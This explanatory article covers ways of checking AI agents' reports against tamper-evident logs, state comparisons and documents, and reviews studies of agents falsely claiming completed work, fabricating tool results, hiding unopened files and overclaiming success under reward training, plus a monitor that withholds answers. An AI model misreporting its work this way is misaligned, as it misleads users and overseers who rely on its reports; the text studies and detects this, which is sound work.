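### Hashing and signing one entry

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes signed log entries, or receipts, in a system called NabaOS. When the model requests a tool call, the runtime (the software that runs the agent) carries it out and writes the receipt. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but never the signing key. In Basu's example, an email search finds three messages, and the extracted details include "Alice" and "Deadline update". The runtime signs the receipt for this search in four steps.

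1. It writes the search parameters in a standard format, so that the same parameters always produce the same text.
2. It puts this text through SHA-256, a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. The runtime hashes the tool's raw output as well.
3. It joins five items into a message m: the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time.
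4. It computes a signature from m and a secret key K, using a method called HMAC:

signature = H((K ⊕ b) ‖ H((K ⊕ a) ‖ m))

Here H is SHA-256, ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ combines the key K with the fixed constants a and b to make two different versions of the key. To verify the receipt, a checker that has K repeats the calculation and compares the results.

If someone later changes the stored output from three emails to five, its hash no longer matches the one on the receipt. Replacing the hash on the receipt changes m, so the signature fails, and making a new signature requires K. A hash without a key would give much less protection, because anyone who changed the output could compute the new hash.

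The receipt also has fields for the number of results and the extracted details, but neither is in m. Under the printed formula, someone could change the result count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature, although Basu writes that such a change would invalidate it. A checker that still has the raw output can confirm its hash and recount the emails, so the signature protects the count indirectly. But in the procedure Basu describes, the checker compares the model's number with the unsigned field. Signing every field would fix this. The printed receipt also lacks a run identifier and a field for errors.

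Anyone who can verify an HMAC receipt can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key. The railway therefore could not safely give the key to a customer who disputes its log. Public-key signatures use a private key to sign and a different, public key to verify, so more people can safely check a record. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) compared the two methods on 832 signed manifests, which carry the requirements that one agent passes to another. Both methods accepted the same 654 and rejected the same 178, so public-key signatures caught no additional errors.

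Signing entries one at a time also leaves deletions undetected, because the remaining signatures stay valid. Maxwell's log numbers its entries and links each one to those before it. In simplified form, the link for entry n is cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁ ‖ hₙ), where hₙ is that entry's hash. If someone removes entry 7, the link in entry 8 no longer matches the entries before it. Removing the last few entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, so someone outside the system should keep a copy of a recent link.

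### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the key made the entry and that the signed fields have not changed since, but not that the content is true. In *Signed but Not Safe*, all 129 manifests that already contained an error when the software signed them passed verification, with either kind of key. Basu and Maxwell both state that their systems do not protect against a tool that returns false data.

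A signature also does not prove that the log is complete. A chain shows when an entry is missing from the middle, but it cannot detect a call that was never logged, because that call leaves no gap.

It also matters whose words the signature covers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that two of four model vendors sign parts of their models' output. Anthropic, for instance, signs the passages in which its model Claude reasons before answering, so that its own service can recognise them when a customer sends them back. If a signed passage contains "I have already checked the Montreal region", the signature shows that Claude produced that sentence, but not that it did the check. Outsiders also can't use these signatures to verify the origin themselves.

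### Basu's test of receipts

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios, each with a user's request, simulated tool outputs and an answer from a language model. The answer was correct in 600 scenarios. In the other 1,200, Basu had inserted one of six types of error into a correct answer, with 200 scenarios for each type. The scenarios were split equally among English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. NabaOS detected 91% of the errors, raised a false alarm on 4% of the correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. The best of the other methods, a classifier trained on features of the answer's text, detected 68% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 10%. Asking the model twice and comparing the answers detected 45%.

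| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct finding | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

NabaOS also gives answers a trust level, and 98.7% of the claims at the highest level, "Fully Verified", were correct. Basu attributes most of the remaining 1.3% to wrong tool output, which the model had repeated accurately and the runtime had signed. Basu describes inserting errors only into the answers, so it is unclear how wrong tool output got into the test.

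The overall rate of 91% doesn't match the table. All six types were equally frequent, so the overall rate should be the average of their rates, which is 87.2%. The difference is more than 40 of the 1,200 answers. The rates for the four languages do average 91%, although they come from the same answers. The gap is larger for one of the simpler methods, which searches for suspicious patterns in the text. Its overall rate is 35%, but its average over the six types is 24.5%. Also, with 200 scenarios per type, every rate should be a multiple of 0.5%, but none of the six is. Averaging over several runs could produce such numbers, but Basu does not mention repeated runs.

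The test also favours receipts because its inserted errors include wrong counts and wrong facts, and a receipt has fields for the count and the extracted facts. Real errors can be harder to match to a field. Basu acknowledges that receipts may miss a subtly misleading paraphrase and that inserted errors may differ from natural ones. NabaOS also asks the model to label each claim with its source, which Claude did about 92% of the time and open models about 85%.

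Basu is the paper's only author and built both the system and the test. Basu claims to have measured how well NabaOS compares an agent's text with receipts, but Maxwell lists it among the tools that do not make this comparison. The two may be describing different versions. The case for receipts rests mostly on how they work, since a lookup will reveal when a claim cites a receipt that does not exist. The 91% is best read as a provisional result on errors made to suit the method.

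### The logging duty in the EU's AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify when a system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. They must also help the provider to monitor the system after sale and the organisation using it to monitor its operation.

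The article lists required log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

A log can therefore satisfy the wording of Article 12 and still be of little use for checking a model's claims. The article does not mention tool arguments or signatures, or require software independent of the model to write the entries. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures lie in how people delegate to the system and oversee it.

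The duty in Article 12 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it by Regulation 2026/1744. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. The stated reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A railway's booking assistant would probably fall outside both annexes, so the railway would have to decide whether to keep such a log.

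## Checking what an agent says it did against the log

With a log that the model does not write, a checker can go through an agent's report claim by claim. This takes four steps.

1. List the claims. A claim may be about an action ("I sent the file"), a result ("the search found two flights") or an absence ("there are no unpaid invoices").
2. Match each claim to an executed call. The call must belong to the same run and use a tool that could have done what the agent describes. A request that the server refused to carry out shows only that the agent tried.
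3. Compare the details. The checker compares the report with the arguments as executed and with the returned values. If the call should have changed something, the checker also looks at the state afterwards.
4. Give a verdict of supported, contradicted or not found.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post about false impressions of success in coding sessions, includes an instruction for the first step, listing the agent's claims. The instruction covers every message the agent directs at the user, including notes attached to code changes, and gives typical forms such as "Done", ticked checkboxes and reported measurements. It excludes plans, questions, honest hedges and accurate descriptions. However, a checker cannot know that a description is accurate before checking it, so it is safer to list the true claims too. Including them also provides the total needed to calculate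 an error rate.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an assistant to catch up on this week's mail from Alice and Bob and to arrange a meeting with Alice. The log of the run contains two calls.

| Time | Tool | Arguments as executed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | search_mail | from Alice, since Monday | 3 messages |
| 10:02:40 | create_event | with Alice, Thursday 14:00 | rejected, slot taken |

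The assistant then reports: "Alice has sent five messages this week and seems worried. Your meeting with her is booked for Thursday at two. Bob hasn't written."

| Claim | Kind | What the checker finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice sent five messages this week | result | a search of the whole week returned three | contradicted |
| The meeting is booked | action | a rejected request, and no such meeting in the calendar | contradicted |
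| Bob has not written | absence | no search for Bob | not found |
| Alice seems worried | inference | three messages, but no field for mood | not found |

To check the message count, the checker confirms that the search covered the period in the claim, then compares the claimed count with the search result. If the search had covered only today, a result of three messages would not contradict a claim of five for the week.

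Checking the assistant's claim that the meeting "is booked" requires the calendar as well as the log. The log shows that the calendar rejected the assistant's request, so "I booked the meeting" would be false. But if Alice had already put the same meeting in the requested slot, the calendar would also have rejected the request, and the meeting would still be booked. The calendar shows a dental appointment in that slot, so the claim is false.

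This log doesn't show whether Bob wrote. But the sentence about Bob also implies that the assistant looked, and the log shows that it didn't, provided that every mail search is logged. The checker should report this finding separately, because it means the assistant had no basis for the claim, even if the claim is true. To support the claim, the log would need to show a search for Bob's messages that covered the whole week, finished without an error and returned nothing.

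The claim that Alice seems worried is an inference from messages the assistant did receive. A program cannot compare a mood with a returned value, so it outputs *not found*. A person who reads the stored messages may reach a firmer verdict, for instance if Alice wrote that she is losing sleep over the deadline.

### False reports of real work

Many false claims are based on a real, successful tool call. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) classified 339 claims from real coding sessions in which a developer disputed the agent's report and the agent conceded. In 69.3% of them, the agent overstated what its work had achieved. The agent simply misread an observation in only 13.3%. For example, one agent added four to-do items to a list of six and reported fourteen.

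In one case the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a server and reported "Done". It had pushed to the project's main repository, but the pull request (the proposal that the developer wanted updated) drew its code from a contributor's copy. In another, the agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed on an older version. A checker that only looked for a successful push or a passing health check would have marked both claims *supported*, so it also has to compare the destination and the version.

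A third agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a simulated client. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. When it said this, the log held no test with the real services, so the right verdict was *not found*. The user then tried the plugin at once and it hung, which contradicted the claim.

These cases come from reports that a developer noticed and challenged, so they cannot show how common the problem is. To estimate that, Yang and colleagues drew a random sample of 435 reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the trace contradicted it or if it went further than the trace supported, so the figure is not a rate of false statements.

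The same team built a detector by giving GPT-6 Astra the report, the trace and their list of error types. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was given a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of its flags were right. Some of the improvement may come simply from telling the detector what the annotators would count as unfaithful.

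These percentages imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims in the test, or one in five, were unfaithful. The reports averaged nearly six claims each, so errors scattered at random would probably have affected more than half of the reports. The actual figure was 37%, which suggests that unfaithful claims cluster in some reports.

Every checker needs a rule, set in advance, for which side effects of a command it may assume. In one of the detector's false alarms, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The trace showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded, but nobody looked for the file afterwards. The detector rejected the claim for lack of confirmation, but the annotators accepted it because the command normally creates that file.

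### Scoring traces without a judge

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, April 2026, later revised) tested how much checking against the log changes an evaluation's results. The study re-scored 33,583 traces from 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Each agent ran a different model in the same test software. For 12,673 of the traces, only the final answer and the number of steps survive, so the full check was possible only on the other 20,910.

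The check is a program, the validator, with four components:

- Tools: the agent executed every required call, in the required order where order matters.
- Parameters: each of these calls had the right arguments, as executed.
- State: if the task was to change something, the successful changes were exactly the required ones.
- Answer: every required value appears in the answer, and every temperature, price, date or similar value comes from the right tool result, the user's question or a simple calculation.

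A trace counts as correct only if it passes every component that applies. Most of the simulated tools always return the same result for the same arguments, so the program can recompute what the right call would have returned. The program reproduced all 10,396 stored results it replayed, apart from the current dates in forecasts.

The earlier scoring methods compared the answer with a stored reference text, but the references only described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and contained no temperatures. The simplest method accepted an answer if it contained any of the first three longer words of the reference, so almost any answer about the weather in Mumbai would pass.

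Gemini-2.0-Flash was right in 63.4% of 306 traces by this method, but in 5.6% by the validator. The model had executed no tool in 94% of those traces. o3-mini scored higher by the validator, at 77.1% against 54.3%, although on only 35 traces. The two methods' rankings of the seven models were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.14, where 1 means the same order.

### When the validator and people disagreed

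Three people also labelled 100 of the traces as correct or incorrect, and all three agreed on 91. The validator could score 85 of the 100, and it differed from the majority of the annotators on 18. Gurram then compared these 18 with the recomputed tool results, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none. The other two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result. In four, it had rightly declined to act, for example to book an occupied slot, but the annotators marked this as wrong because, in the reference, the booking went through.

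The annotators had seen the same uninformative references as the text-matching program, so they agreed with one another but lacked the evidence to judge correctly. The score of 16 to none still supports the validator less than it seems to, because a single adjudicator settled the cases using the same recomputed results that the validator uses. This tests whether the validator applies its standard correctly, but testing the standard itself would require people who had read the logs.

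### Errors in the answer keys

To check a trace, the validator also needs a list of the calls the task required. The benchmark came with an answer key for each task, a stored sequence of correct calls, but Gurram found that the key contradicted the user's question in 360 of the 945 tasks the validator could score. The program that generated the tasks had often drawn a random value for the question and then drawn again for the key, so a question could ask about one product while the key required a call about another. Some keys also did not account for conditions such as "if it is in stock".

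Gurram replaced the stored sequences with sequences derived from the wording of each question. With the stored sequences, overall accuracy across the seven models would have been 27.5% instead of 46.8%. Gurram developed the replacement rules while looking at some of the same data, which creates a risk of its own. Changing any one of 20 finer choices, such as how to compare times written in different formats, moved overall accuracy by at most 2.7 points.

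### The effect of one wrong argument

In a further experiment, the test software replaced one argument in the model's first call with a valid but wrong value before running the call. If the model asked for the weather in London, it might receive the weather in Manchester. Gurram compared 1,085 such runs with runs of the same model on the same task without the replacement.

| Scoring method | Wrong without the replacement | Wrong with it | Difference in points |
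|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 |
| Majority of three model judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 |
| Text matching | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 |

The 95% confidence interval for the validator's difference is 18.4 to 25.5 points, and the interval for the judges includes zero. The judges detected few changes because they compared answers with the task descriptions and marked two thirds of the answers wrong even without the replacement. Among the 376 pairs in which the run with the wrong value had at least one executed call and no rejected calls, the validator's difference was 44.7 points.

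The validator counts an uncorrected argument as a failure by definition, but this accounts for little of the effect. Of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, 157 failed because the agent never repeated the call with the right value. In 135 of those 157, the answer also failed, because the right tool result did not support its values.

The model's request still has London as the city, so a checker has to compare the city in the executed call with the city in the user's question.

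### Tool results without a tool call

Gurram also counted how often an agent reported a tool's result when no tool had returned anything. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a model judge flagged, so the true rates are probably higher.

Much of the cause was the test software, which allowed a model to write a tool request and a final answer in the same output. When both were present, the software took the answer and ended the run before calling the tool. This pattern appeared in 462 of the 469 traces in which a proprietary model made no tool call. The answer contained whatever result the model had expected. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of traces with this software, and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

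Fabrication can also make a model look robust, because a model that never calls a tool cannot receive the weather for the wrong city. The replacement therefore had almost no effect on Gemini-2.0-Flash, which was wrong in about 95% of cases with or without it.

### A monitor that withholds answers

A program that needs little compute could run during the task and withhold suspicious answers. The monitor in Gurram's study withholds an answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, it withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks answered wrongly, as judged by text matching, fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Most of the drop came from answering less often, since withholding the same number of answers at random would have reduced the share to 37.1%.

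The remaining advantage disappeared when the validator scored the tasks. The monitor withheld its answer on 186 of the tasks that the validator could score. A separate run without the monitor got 100 of these wrong, while 186 tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 that it got wrong. The number rule also reacted to list numbering and parts of dates. The monitor missed replaced arguments because the altered calls ran without an error.

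The models in the study, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, o3-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, are long out of date, and the rates are specific to this setup. The software did not show the models which parameters each tool expected. When Gurram added this information, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The comparison between scoring methods is more likely to carry over, because it used the same traces for each method. The comparison also changed Gurram's conclusions. The first two versions of the paper relied on the reference texts and claimed that the monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools. The revision withdraws that claim.

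### Rules about the order of calls

Some requirements concern the whole procedure. A hospital may require a check for drug interactions before any recommendation, even if the recommendation would have been right without it. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, propose a language for such rules based on linear temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about order in time. The rule

G(search → F cite)

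means that always (G), if the agent calls the search tool, it must at that point or later (F) call the citation tool. Each rule κᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and a trace receives the score

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

If three rules have weights 3, 2 and 1 and the agent breaks the one with weight 2, the score is 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67. Software can also check some rules before each call and block any call that would break them. It cannot enforce the rule about citations this way, because the agent might still cite something until the run ends.

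A rule could require the mail assistant to search for each person it reports as not having written. This would catch the claim about Bob, but someone has to think of the rule beforehand. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that in real use, experts would have to write the rules and that mistakes in them would affect the scores.

Seven models attempted the benchmark's procedures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but averaged 0.735 for following the procedure, while Qwen3-Next-80B gave the right answer in 43.3% of runs and averaged 0.874. An agent can therefore reach the right answer while departing from the procedure, or follow most of the procedure and still get the answer wrong. Blocking a call with a warning, but allowing it if the agent insisted, raised the score for five of the seven models. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst of the three settings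 for four of the seven.

Elkoussy and Perez also define a rule for grounding:

for every e in ent(a), e is in out(τ).

Here ent(a) is the set of identifiers, file paths and numbers in the final answer a, and out(τ) is the set of those in any tool result in the trace τ. In the mail example, the rule would flag the claim about five messages unless a 5 appeared in another result. It would miss the false claim about the booking if the answer's date and time were already in a tool result.

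They tested this rule on 160 questions about where a function or class is defined in public Python projects. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B was right in 49.7% of traces, but none of its right answers passed the grounding rule. The researchers suspect that the models remembered the code from training, because all three were less accurate on less popular projects. An agent that answers from memory can be right that "the function is in this file" but wrong that "I found it in this file".

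More answers passed with a stricter prompt instructing the models to answer only from what they had retrieved, but for the larger models most of the increase came from refusals, which pass automatically because they contain no claims to check. A checker should therefore report how many claims it found as well as how many it rejected.

### Comparing the state before and after

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) argue in *Agent-Diff* that comparing an agent's calls with an expected sequence is unreliable, because different sequences can do the same job and a matching sequence does not guarantee that anything changed. Their method instead copies every table in the database before and after the run and lists the rows that the agent added, deleted or modified. A task might require exactly one new event titled "Telescope Alignment Ceremony". The agent then fails if it changes anything else, except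 fields that the task ignores, such as the time of the last update.

The benchmark has 224 tasks in replicas of the office services Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The nine models tested passed between 29% (Llama 4 Scout) and 76% (DeepSeek V3.2) of the tasks. The method scores the agent's work without using the agent's report, but its list of changes can be used to check that report.

An unchanged calendar would show that the mail assistant had booked nothing. The comparison would also reveal whether the assistant had deleted the dental appointment without mentioning it. A claim-by-claim check would miss that deletion because no claim in the report would lead a checker to it. But searching a mailbox changes nothing, so the comparison provides no evidence about the five messages or about Bob. The checker can attribute every change to the assistant only because nobody else uses the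 replica. For a shared calendar, the checker would also need the log.

### Traces annotated by people

Finding some errors takes a reader who understands the work. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) presents Trajel, a collection of 225 traces from multi-agent systems that handle industrial maintenance tasks. In one trace, a user asks whether the water flow in a chiller was abnormal during a certain week. One agent downloads the sensor data, and another runs an anomaly detection tool, which returns an empty result. A third agent then tells the user that there were anomalies. The log contradicts the claim that the tool found any, but the empty result does not show whether the flow was normal or the tool had failed.

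Reviewers sorted the errors into five types:

- factual: a claim that the data contradict
- referential: a mention of something that never occurred in the trace
- logical: a conclusion that does not follow
- procedural: a skipped or invented step
- scope: an action or claim outside the agent's role

At least one error was found in 68.3% of the traces. This figure can't be compared with a rate of false claims, because a true statement counts as an error if the wrong agent makes it.

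A model judge agreed with the reviewers about whether a trace contained an error in 176 of 224 cases, an agreement score of 0.456 after correcting for chance. It did much worse at identifying the type of error. Among the traces that both flagged, the reviewers found logical errors in 19, and the judge named that type in only 4 of them. The judge's instructions include the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and its response, but have no separate field for tool results, which may have made some errors harder to see. Each trace had only one human reviewer, so Badave and colleagues could not measure how often two people would have agreed.

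### False reports of completed work in deployed models

In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 claimed to have taken actions it had no means to take. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to training in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI later trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure.

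Developers now test for this behaviour themselves and publish the results in system cards, the documents released with a new model. According to the same paper, Anthropic's 2026 cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims". In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents (helper agents it delegates work to) without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

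Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company's guide to one of the Anthropic cards, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a test of this kind, the model receives a finished transcript containing failures a user would probably miss, and the testers count how often its summary omits them.

Agents did much worse when they had to report on their own unfinished work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduces a benchmark, OverclaimBench, in which twelve models from 2026 reviewed collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. A program then checked the trace, counting a file as opened once a tool had returned one line that occurred in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

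A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each report with the list of unopened files. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in a further 27.5% it did not mention the unopened files. Checking only the agent's claims would miss this second group, because those reports contain no false statement about the files. To catch these omissions, the checker has to compare the files requested in the task with the reads recorded in the log.

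Claude Fable 5, one of the two models in the card with the 4.6% rate, falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. A failed test appears in the transcript as an event, but an unopened file leaves no event, so the model would have to compare its calls with the list of files to find it. That may explain part of the gap, although the two evaluations also differ in tasks and scoring.

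The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. In a separate experiment with six of the models, telling agents to delegate the reading to subagents led to more complete reviews. When these reviews were still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports, depending on the model, did not disclose it. The researchers made the scenarios demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates should not be applied to everyday tasks.

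For real coding sessions, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes false impressions of success as rare, while Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in more than a third of reports. The post looks for two patterns of misleading success in whole sessions, whereas Yang and colleagues count any unsupported statement about the work, including a wrong number of to-do items. Such small errors can still take time to correct. In the disputed cases that Yang and colleagues followed up, the median was three more messages from the developer and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent work.

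## Checking factual claims against documents

Claims about the world outside the system usually have to be checked against a collection of documents, so the checker has to find a passage relevant to the claim and then interpret it. For example, if an assistant says that the town museum opened in 1974, a log can show that it searched the web for the museum and opened two pages about it, but not whether the date is right.

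Suppose a model tells a visitor: "The town museum opened in 1974. Anna Berg designed most of its early exhibitions. She ran it until 1990 and won a national prize. It is the most charming museum in the region." A checker handles this answer in five steps, each of which can fail in a different way: it splits the answer into claims, sets aside those nobody can check, searches for evidence, judges each remaining claim and combines the verdicts.

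### Splitting the answer into claims

Each claim has to make sense without the rest of the answer. "She ran it until 1990" becomes "Anna Berg ran the town museum until 1990", because a search for the original words would return nothing useful.

A checker can easily drop qualifiers. If it shortens the second sentence to "Anna Berg designed the museum's early exhibitions", a document that credits one of them to a colleague will contradict the shortened claim but not the model's original sentence, which included "most of". *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), a benchmark of the whole fact-checking procedure, therefore uses a prompt that asks for sub-claims with the same meaning and intent as the original.

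Models are good at splitting simple text into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers about people, science and geography. One claim changed a fact, and 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense. Legal and medical answers contain more conditions and exceptions, so models probably make more errors when splitting them.

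Some statements cannot be checked in isolation. *HalluHard*, which tests models over several turns of conversation, includes programming questions. Its judge evaluates each answer to these questions as a whole, because an answer may define a function and then use it. If the function were checked alone, a web search would find nothing, and the checker would wrongly mark it as fabricated.

The size of a claim also affects the score. Suppose a model writes "Anna Berg ran the town museum until 1990", but Berg left in 1988. The sentence scores 0% if it is counted as one claim, because that claim is false. If it is split into "Anna Berg ran the town museum" and "she left in 1990", it scores 50%, because only the first claim is true. Scores are comparable only if all the answers were split by the same method.

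### Choosing what to check

The checker drops the claim that the museum is the most charming in the region because it can't be checked against any document. The checker usually drops advice, greetings and guesses about the future too.

A strict checker might drop the claim "Anna Berg won a national prize" as uncheckable because it doesn't name the prize. But vague praise is easy to invent, so dropping it leaves one of the model's riskier claims untested. The opposite mistake is to keep statements such as "a museum displays objects", which are always supported and raise the score without testing anything.

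### Searching for evidence

The checker can search a single article, a fixed collection or the whole web. Qi and colleagues separate methods that consult a knowledge base from those that search online. A single article on the right subject takes little effort to search and rarely leads the checker to confuse two people, but the checker will mark every true claim the article omits as *not found*. The web covers far more, but it includes pages that nobody has checked.

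*IUQ* (2026) describes the usual method for a single article. A program cuts the article into passages, and a small model turns each passage and each claim into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The program then returns the passages whose lists are closest to the claim's. A close passage may neither support nor contradict the claim. For example, "The council hopes to open a museum in 1974" shares most of its words with the first claim but doesn't show that the museum opened.

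Shared names cause a different error. A search for "Anna Berg national prize" may return an accurate article about a swimmer called Anna Berg who won one. The article supports the claim word for word, so the judge has no reason to reject the article unless the claim identifies the right person, as in "Anna Berg, the director of the town museum, won a national prize". Even then, the checker should look for a second matching detail, such as the town or the dates.

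The checker must also decide how much of each page to read. Search engines return snippets, a line or two around the matching words, and some checkers read nothing else. As *HalluHard* points out, the decisive sentence may be in a footnote or a table further down the page, so a true claim can look unsupported. An ambiguous snippet can also make a false claim look supported. The benchmark's own checker runs up to five rounds of search with five results each, and typically opens at most two web pages and one PDF per round. It keeps the passages most relevant to the claim, about 1,500 words in total, and a model decides when the evidence is sufficient.

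### Judging a claim against a passage

Suppose the checker reads in a local newsletter that Berg "stepped back from the museum at the end of the 1980s". This roughly supports the claim that she ran the museum but fits poorly with "until 1990". Splitting the claim further would not help much, because the doubt is about one date. The checker needs a rule for claims that a passage only partly supports, and the strictest rule is to require support for every detail.

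*HalluHard* applies that rule. In one of its examples, a model cites the question set SimpleQA and describes it as a collection of challenging questions on diverse topics and "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA exists and most of the description fits, but the set requires answers that do not change over time, so the judge marks the whole claim as a hallucination. A checker that split the description into separate claims would have found one false claim among several true ones.

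### Combining the verdicts

Imagine a longer answer about the museum with 12 checkable claims. The documents support 9 of them and contradict 1, and the checker finds nothing on the other 2. Precision is the share of claims that are supported, but the two missing claims can count in two ways:

- If *not found* counts as an error, precision is 9/12 = 75%.
- If the checker excludes those claims, precision is 9/10 = 90%.

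The first convention counts both missing claims as false. The second in effect counts them as true at the same rate as the other ten. If those ten verdicts are right, the true share lies between 9/12 and 11/12, or 75% and 92%. Narrowing that range requires some idea of how much the documents cover.

Now suppose that a second model answers the same question, also with 12 claims.

| Model | Supported | Contradicted | Not found | Precision if *not found* is an error | Precision if excluded |
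|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 2 | 75% | 90% |
| B | 10 | 2 | 0 | 83% | 83% |

Model B ranks higher under the first convention and model A under the second, although the verdicts are the same under both. The first convention favours models that keep to well-documented facts, while the second favours models whose errors are too obscure for any document to contradict.

The choice of denominator has the same effect in published results. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) checked whether the software packages recommended by five models exist. Of the packages GPT-5.4-mini named, 5.02% did not exist. This was the highest rate of the five, although the difference from two of the others was not statistically significant. As a share of all its responses, the rate was 2.15%, the lowest of the five. The model refused 31.51% of requests, and a refusal contains no invented packages.

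Precision also doesn't measure how much information a model gives the user. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gave ten models the same prompts and looked up the references they produced. GPT-5-mini invented 11.4% of its 3,555 references, and GPT-4o-mini invented 45.3% of its 7,824. GPT-5-mini is much safer for someone who copies references without checking them. But GPT-4o-mini produced more real references (4,282 versus 3,149), which may matter more to someone who looks up every one.

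Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed a score that takes the amount into account, in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Let S be the number of supported claims, P the precision, and K the number of supported facts that a reader would want. Recall is R = min(S/K, 1), and the score is

F = 2PR / (P + R).

If K is 20, model A, with 9 of its 12 claims supported, has P = 0.75 and R = 0.45, so F ≈ 0.56. A model that makes one safe claim has perfect precision but R = 0.05, so its score is about 0.10. K depends on the reader, since someone who wants only the opening date needs one fact. Recall here measures how many facts the answer contains, not whether they are the important ones.

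### From FEVER to SAFE

The 2018 FEVER dataset made the full procedure, from search to verdict, into a standard test. Systems checked claims against a fixed copy of Wikipedia's introductory sections. Each claim came from a single Wikipedia sentence, sometimes altered, so the claims did not need splitting and a relevant page nearly always existed. The best system that Thorne and colleagues built gave the right verdict on 50.9% of claims, compared with about 33% for guessing. It gave the right verdict with the right evidence on only 31.9%, so more than a third of its correct verdicts rested on the wrong sentences or too few of them.

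*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) uses claims that people argue about, which are seldom rewritten encyclopedia sentences. Its 4,568 claims come from investigations by 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators broke each claim into questions and answered them from web pages. The pages had to predate the claim, because a later page might repeat the fact-checkers' conclusion. The dataset has a fourth verdict for claims that have conflicting evidence or that cherry-pick it, as when a politician quotes a true figure from the one year in which it was favourable. Agreement between annotators on the verdict was 0.62, compared with 0.68 for FEVER.

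*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) evaluates long answers from models, which neither dataset covers. Models wrote biographies, and the record was each person's Wikipedia article. The paper splits each biography into short claims and reports the share that the article supports. ChatGPT scored 58%. Claims that the article omits count as unsupported, so if the article is accurate, the score is a lower bound on the share of claims that are true. The score also excludes biographies that a model declines to write, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people.

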